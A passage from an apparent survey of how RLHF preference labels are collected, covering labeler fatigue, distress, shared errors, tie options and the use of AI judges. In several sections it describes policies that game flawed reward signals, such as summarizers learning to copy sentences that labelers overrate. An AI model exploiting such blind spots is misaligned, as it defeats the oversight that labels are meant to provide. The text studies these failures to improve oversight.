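*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared three ways of recording a preference. People who simply chose between two answers took 45 seconds per example, and their quality score fell by 0.08 per hour. Those who used a five-point scale took 53 seconds, and their score fell by 0.06 per hour. Those who used a format based on a kind of fuzzy logic that represents hesitation took 38 seconds, and their score fell by 0.03 per hour. Each group had only five people, so differences between individuals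 could explain the results.

Related work suggests that labeling sessions should be short. People who labeled conversations in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) began to show fatigue after an hour. A tool designed for the task reduced their reported mental effort but did not noticeably change their speed.

Drift can also build up over weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three students to label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Over seven batches of 500 tweets, chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the students gave increasingly long runs of identical labels, a possible sign of inattention. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9.

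Fatigue is only one possible explanation. The students' labeling sped up most before their agreement fell, and they were no more likely to disagree on tweets they labeled quickly. The best predictor of agreement was how close together the three students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, which spread the work out. Students who labeled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side, which could have inflated the early agreement.

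Drift is especially a problem when a developer collects labels in rounds. The newest policy's outputs always come last, so any change in the labelers' standards coincides with a change in what they are judging, and the reward model's training data mixes the two effects. A developer could separate them by including the same set of old comparisons in every round. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different labelers to measure agreement, which added about 20% to the number of labels. Repeating a few fixed comparisons over time would add far fewer.

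*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes assigning work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but its annotators were simulated, and their fatigue was assumed to rise after a set number of labels.

### Exposure to disturbing outputs

Searching for harmful outputs means somebody may have to read them. The best evidence on how this affects people comes from content moderators, who review material that users post online. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed moderators at an international company. Over a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a quarter had low wellbeing. The survey was designed to replicate two earlier ones, and its results mostly matched theirs.

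Preference labelers may be better or worse off than content moderators. Moderators often view graphic images and videos, and some view very large numbers of them, while a labeler usually reads text that a model invented. But *When Testing AI Tests Us* points to an extra burden for red-teamers, the people who deliberately provoke a model into harmful behavior. They repeatedly have to think of ways to produce disturbing material and document what they see. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did this kind of work when they collected the harmlessness data.

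Automated search could remove the need to invent harmful requests. People would still have to read the results, but the amount of reading can be small. Judging the 2,000 or so pairs from two rounds of Adv-RM would take about 27 hours at 48 seconds each, or roughly half an hour for each of 50 people, and most of the answers would be strange rather than upsetting.

Strain could also change the labels themselves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressed labelers may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. With $p_0$ for the usual probability of choosing such a response, $f$ for the share of labels given under strain, and $\delta$ for the change that strain causes, the average probability becomes

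$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one illustration, strain affects 20% of labels and makes labelers 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the supportive response in those cases. This raises the average preference for it by 3 percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits these labels exactly gives the supportive response a reward advantage of 0.12. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, optimization multiplies that response's odds against the alternative by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce the shift.

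Shared working conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels are as precise as those of about 48 independent people.

All of this is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and acknowledge that direct evidence about strain among preference labelers is limited. They propose checking whether preferences drift as labelers see more sensitive prompts, which would require records that companies rarely publish.

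There is even less evidence on remedies. Bai and colleagues warned crowdworkers about upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. This is a sensible protection, but the people who stay may be those the material bothers least, and they may judge outputs differently from other people. Rotating workers between tasks spreads the exposure more evenly, but if strain carries over from one task to the next, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect it might, rotation could also let it affect ordinary comparisons. A break between tasks would be safer than an immediate switch.

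Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that training in practical problem-solving may help moderators, and the researchers call for broader evaluation of the wellbeing services that employers offer. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests altering the images moderators see as a way to protect them. Text has no close equivalent, since a labeler has to read an answer to judge it. There is little evidence on how daily limits or higher pay affect preference labelers' wellbeing or the quality of their labels. Limits are still a reasonable precaution, and they are practical because a targeted search requires few labels.

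### Errors that labelers share

Collecting more labels averages out random errors but not errors that labelers share. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one. A majority vote of nine labelers would be right only 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single labeler. A reward model fitted to many of these labels would learn the 60% preference accurately. With $\beta = 0.1$, optimization would multiply the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

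A policy therefore moves toward outputs that people misjudge, as well as those that the reward model misjudges. For example, Ziegler and colleagues' summarization policies learned to copy whole sentences, possibly because some labelers took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Labelers did not prefer the resulting summaries to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source. More labels from the same people would have reinforced the preference for copying.

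None of the usual ways of directing labels can detect this. The ensemble's members will agree, because the labels consistently favor the same feature. A search for answers that the reward model overrates will find the copied summaries, but labelers will rate them as good. High agreement between labelers doesn't rule out the problem either, since people who use the same shortcut will agree with one another.

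The remedy is a better-informed judge, who can be an expert or an ordinary labeler with more time or better tools. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to check claims on the internet but prohibited language models, which might have replaced the annotator's judgment with a model's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends concrete criteria with examples, such as asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written. Ziegler and colleagues could have separated copying from accuracy by asking whether each summary was in its own words.

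Labelers need specific expertise, because those who know a field only roughly may be easier for a persuasive output to sway. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to review cases in which an AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. Experts kept their own answer 15% to 17% of the time, whether the question was close to their field or one they had written about a topic they knew intimately. In the remaining cases, experts with less specific knowledge more often adopted the AI judge's answer, while those with more tended to treat the difference as a matter of opinion.

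Experts are too expensive to judge every comparison, but a developer can use them to check other labelers. Having experts recheck 100 comparisons of the optimized policy's outputs would take about 26 hours and cost about $820 at the rates Hwang and colleagues paid. The developer could then estimate how often ordinary labelers choose the wrong answer, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If ordinary labelers are usually right, the developer can buy more of their labels, but more labels will make the policy worse if they cover a kind of output on which those labelers are right less than half the time.

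### Making comparisons answerable

Some comparisons have no useful answer, and labelers need a way to say so. The students who compared stories could not declare a tie, so their 51.9% agreement may partly reflect forced choices between stories they liked equally. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both responses as invalid, and removed a comparison if any annotator did so. This is valuable when a search produces gibberish, because a forced choice between two such outputs adds a random label.

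A tie is more informative than a skip because it indicates that the two scores should be close. A developer can train on a tie by setting the target probability to 50%, which makes the Bradley-Terry loss lowest when the score gap is zero. Wang and colleagues discarded this information by leaving comparisons with an average preference of zero out of reward model training. If a reward model scores an unusual output far above an ordinary one, a tie between them would be a substantial correction.

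Narrower questions can also make people more consistent. In *EuroExec* (2026), evaluators judged AI answers to the kind of business decisions executives face. Two evaluators' scores on a general rubric correlated at only 0.29, but the shares of checklist items they marked as fulfilled correlated at 0.52. A checklist can miss flaws its author didn't foresee, which is a serious weakness for unusual outputs. Developers should therefore also ask an open question about anything else that is wrong.

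Matching comparisons to annotators' expertise also improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for questions in other languages. Annotators at one of their two labeling companies gave noticeably stronger preferences than those at the other, but the prompts also differed, which may explain the gap. Still, if one group of specialists labels most of the unusual outputs, a reward model could learn that group's habits as if they were differences in quality. Giving every group some of the same comparisons would show whether the groups label differently.

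### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI judges can reduce the human workload by removing comparisons that people don't need to review. In *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. They discarded pairs with equal scores, which offered nothing to learn, and pairs with extremely different scores, which they expected the reward model to rank correctly already. This removed nearly 60% of the pairs. People then reviewed the remaining 54,000 or so and rejected nearly half. Reward models trained on the 30,000 they kept were about one percentage point more accurate than those trained on all 54,000 without human review.

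The filter is reasonable for ordinary answers, but it could hide the most important errors in overoptimized ones. If GPT-4 and the reward model both overrate answers with some flaw, GPT-4 may give the flawed answer a 5 and a plain, correct answer a 1, and no person will see the pair.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to decide which AI labels people should check. GPT-4o first labels every pair. The program fits a reward model to these labels and sorts the pairs by how well its scores match them. It keeps the AI label where the match is strong and reverses it where the scores strongly contradict it. People judge the pairs that fall just short of reversal, where the AI label is likely to be wrong but the scores are less conclusive. The program then gives the human labels four times the usual weight, refits the reward model and repeats the process.

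On Anthropic's data set, human labels on 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% of the pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used DPO to train policies on the resulting labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each policy's outputs to the starting model's.

| Source of labels | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
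|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling 6% or 7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling the 6% or 7% that RLTHF selects | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only, labels as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People only, labels corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last two rows show an important limitation. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the labels it disagreed with, 25% of the Anthropic labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the corrected labels as the truth, both for the "person" answering queries and for measuring accuracy. They explain that human errors would otherwise mix with the hard pairs that their method sends to people.

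Real labelers would make those errors. The corrected labels are also easier for a reward model to learn, because a reward model helped produce them. Correcting them required the full set of human labels that RLTHF is supposed to replace. The experiment is good evidence that choosing which AI labels to check beats checking them at random, but much weaker evidence that 6% or 7% of the usual human effort would be enough in practice.

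People's labels can also improve the AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes retrieving similar comparisons that people have labeled and including them in the judge's prompt as examples. Several models then vote on the answer. Each human judgment can therefore influence many comparisons. This saves labeling effort, but one wrong label can cause errors in many of them.

Deciding which pairs of outputs to send to people depends on recognizing when an AI judge is unreliable. A simple check is to reverse the order of the two outputs and ask again. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) discards a pair if the preference changes, which made reward learning more efficient. A developer could send those pairs to people instead. The check misses mistakes that the judge makes in both orders.

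The story comparisons show how large consistent mistakes can be. An AI judge preferred the story from the reasoning model, which is trained to think at length before answering, in 98.3% of pairs, while the students preferred it in 55.2%. For the two DeepSeek models, the judge preferred the reasoning model's story 95% of the time, while the students preferred it 42.9% of the time. The judge combined five language model configurations that all had the same bias, so choosing pairs for human review based on the configurations' confidence or disagreement would have missed these.

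AI judges do better when the question has a definite answer. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts and AI judges checked whether answers stated particular claims. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.48 between two experts and 0.59 between Claude Sonnet 5 and an expert. According to the paper, this partly reflects disagreement among the experts and does not make the AI judge superior to them. The result still suggests that people add less by checking stated facts than by judging taste, tone or whether an answer is what somebody wanted.

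People should therefore also see a random sample of the comparisons on which the AI judge is confident. Xu and colleagues do this, but for fewer than 0.1% of pairs, or at most about 160 from Anthropic's data set. If one confident label in 500 were wrong because the judge prefers outputs with some flaw, a sample of 160 would miss the flaw 73% of the time, and an optimized policy could learn to produce it regularly. Drawing the sample from the current policy's highest-scoring outputs would make the flaw much easier to catch.
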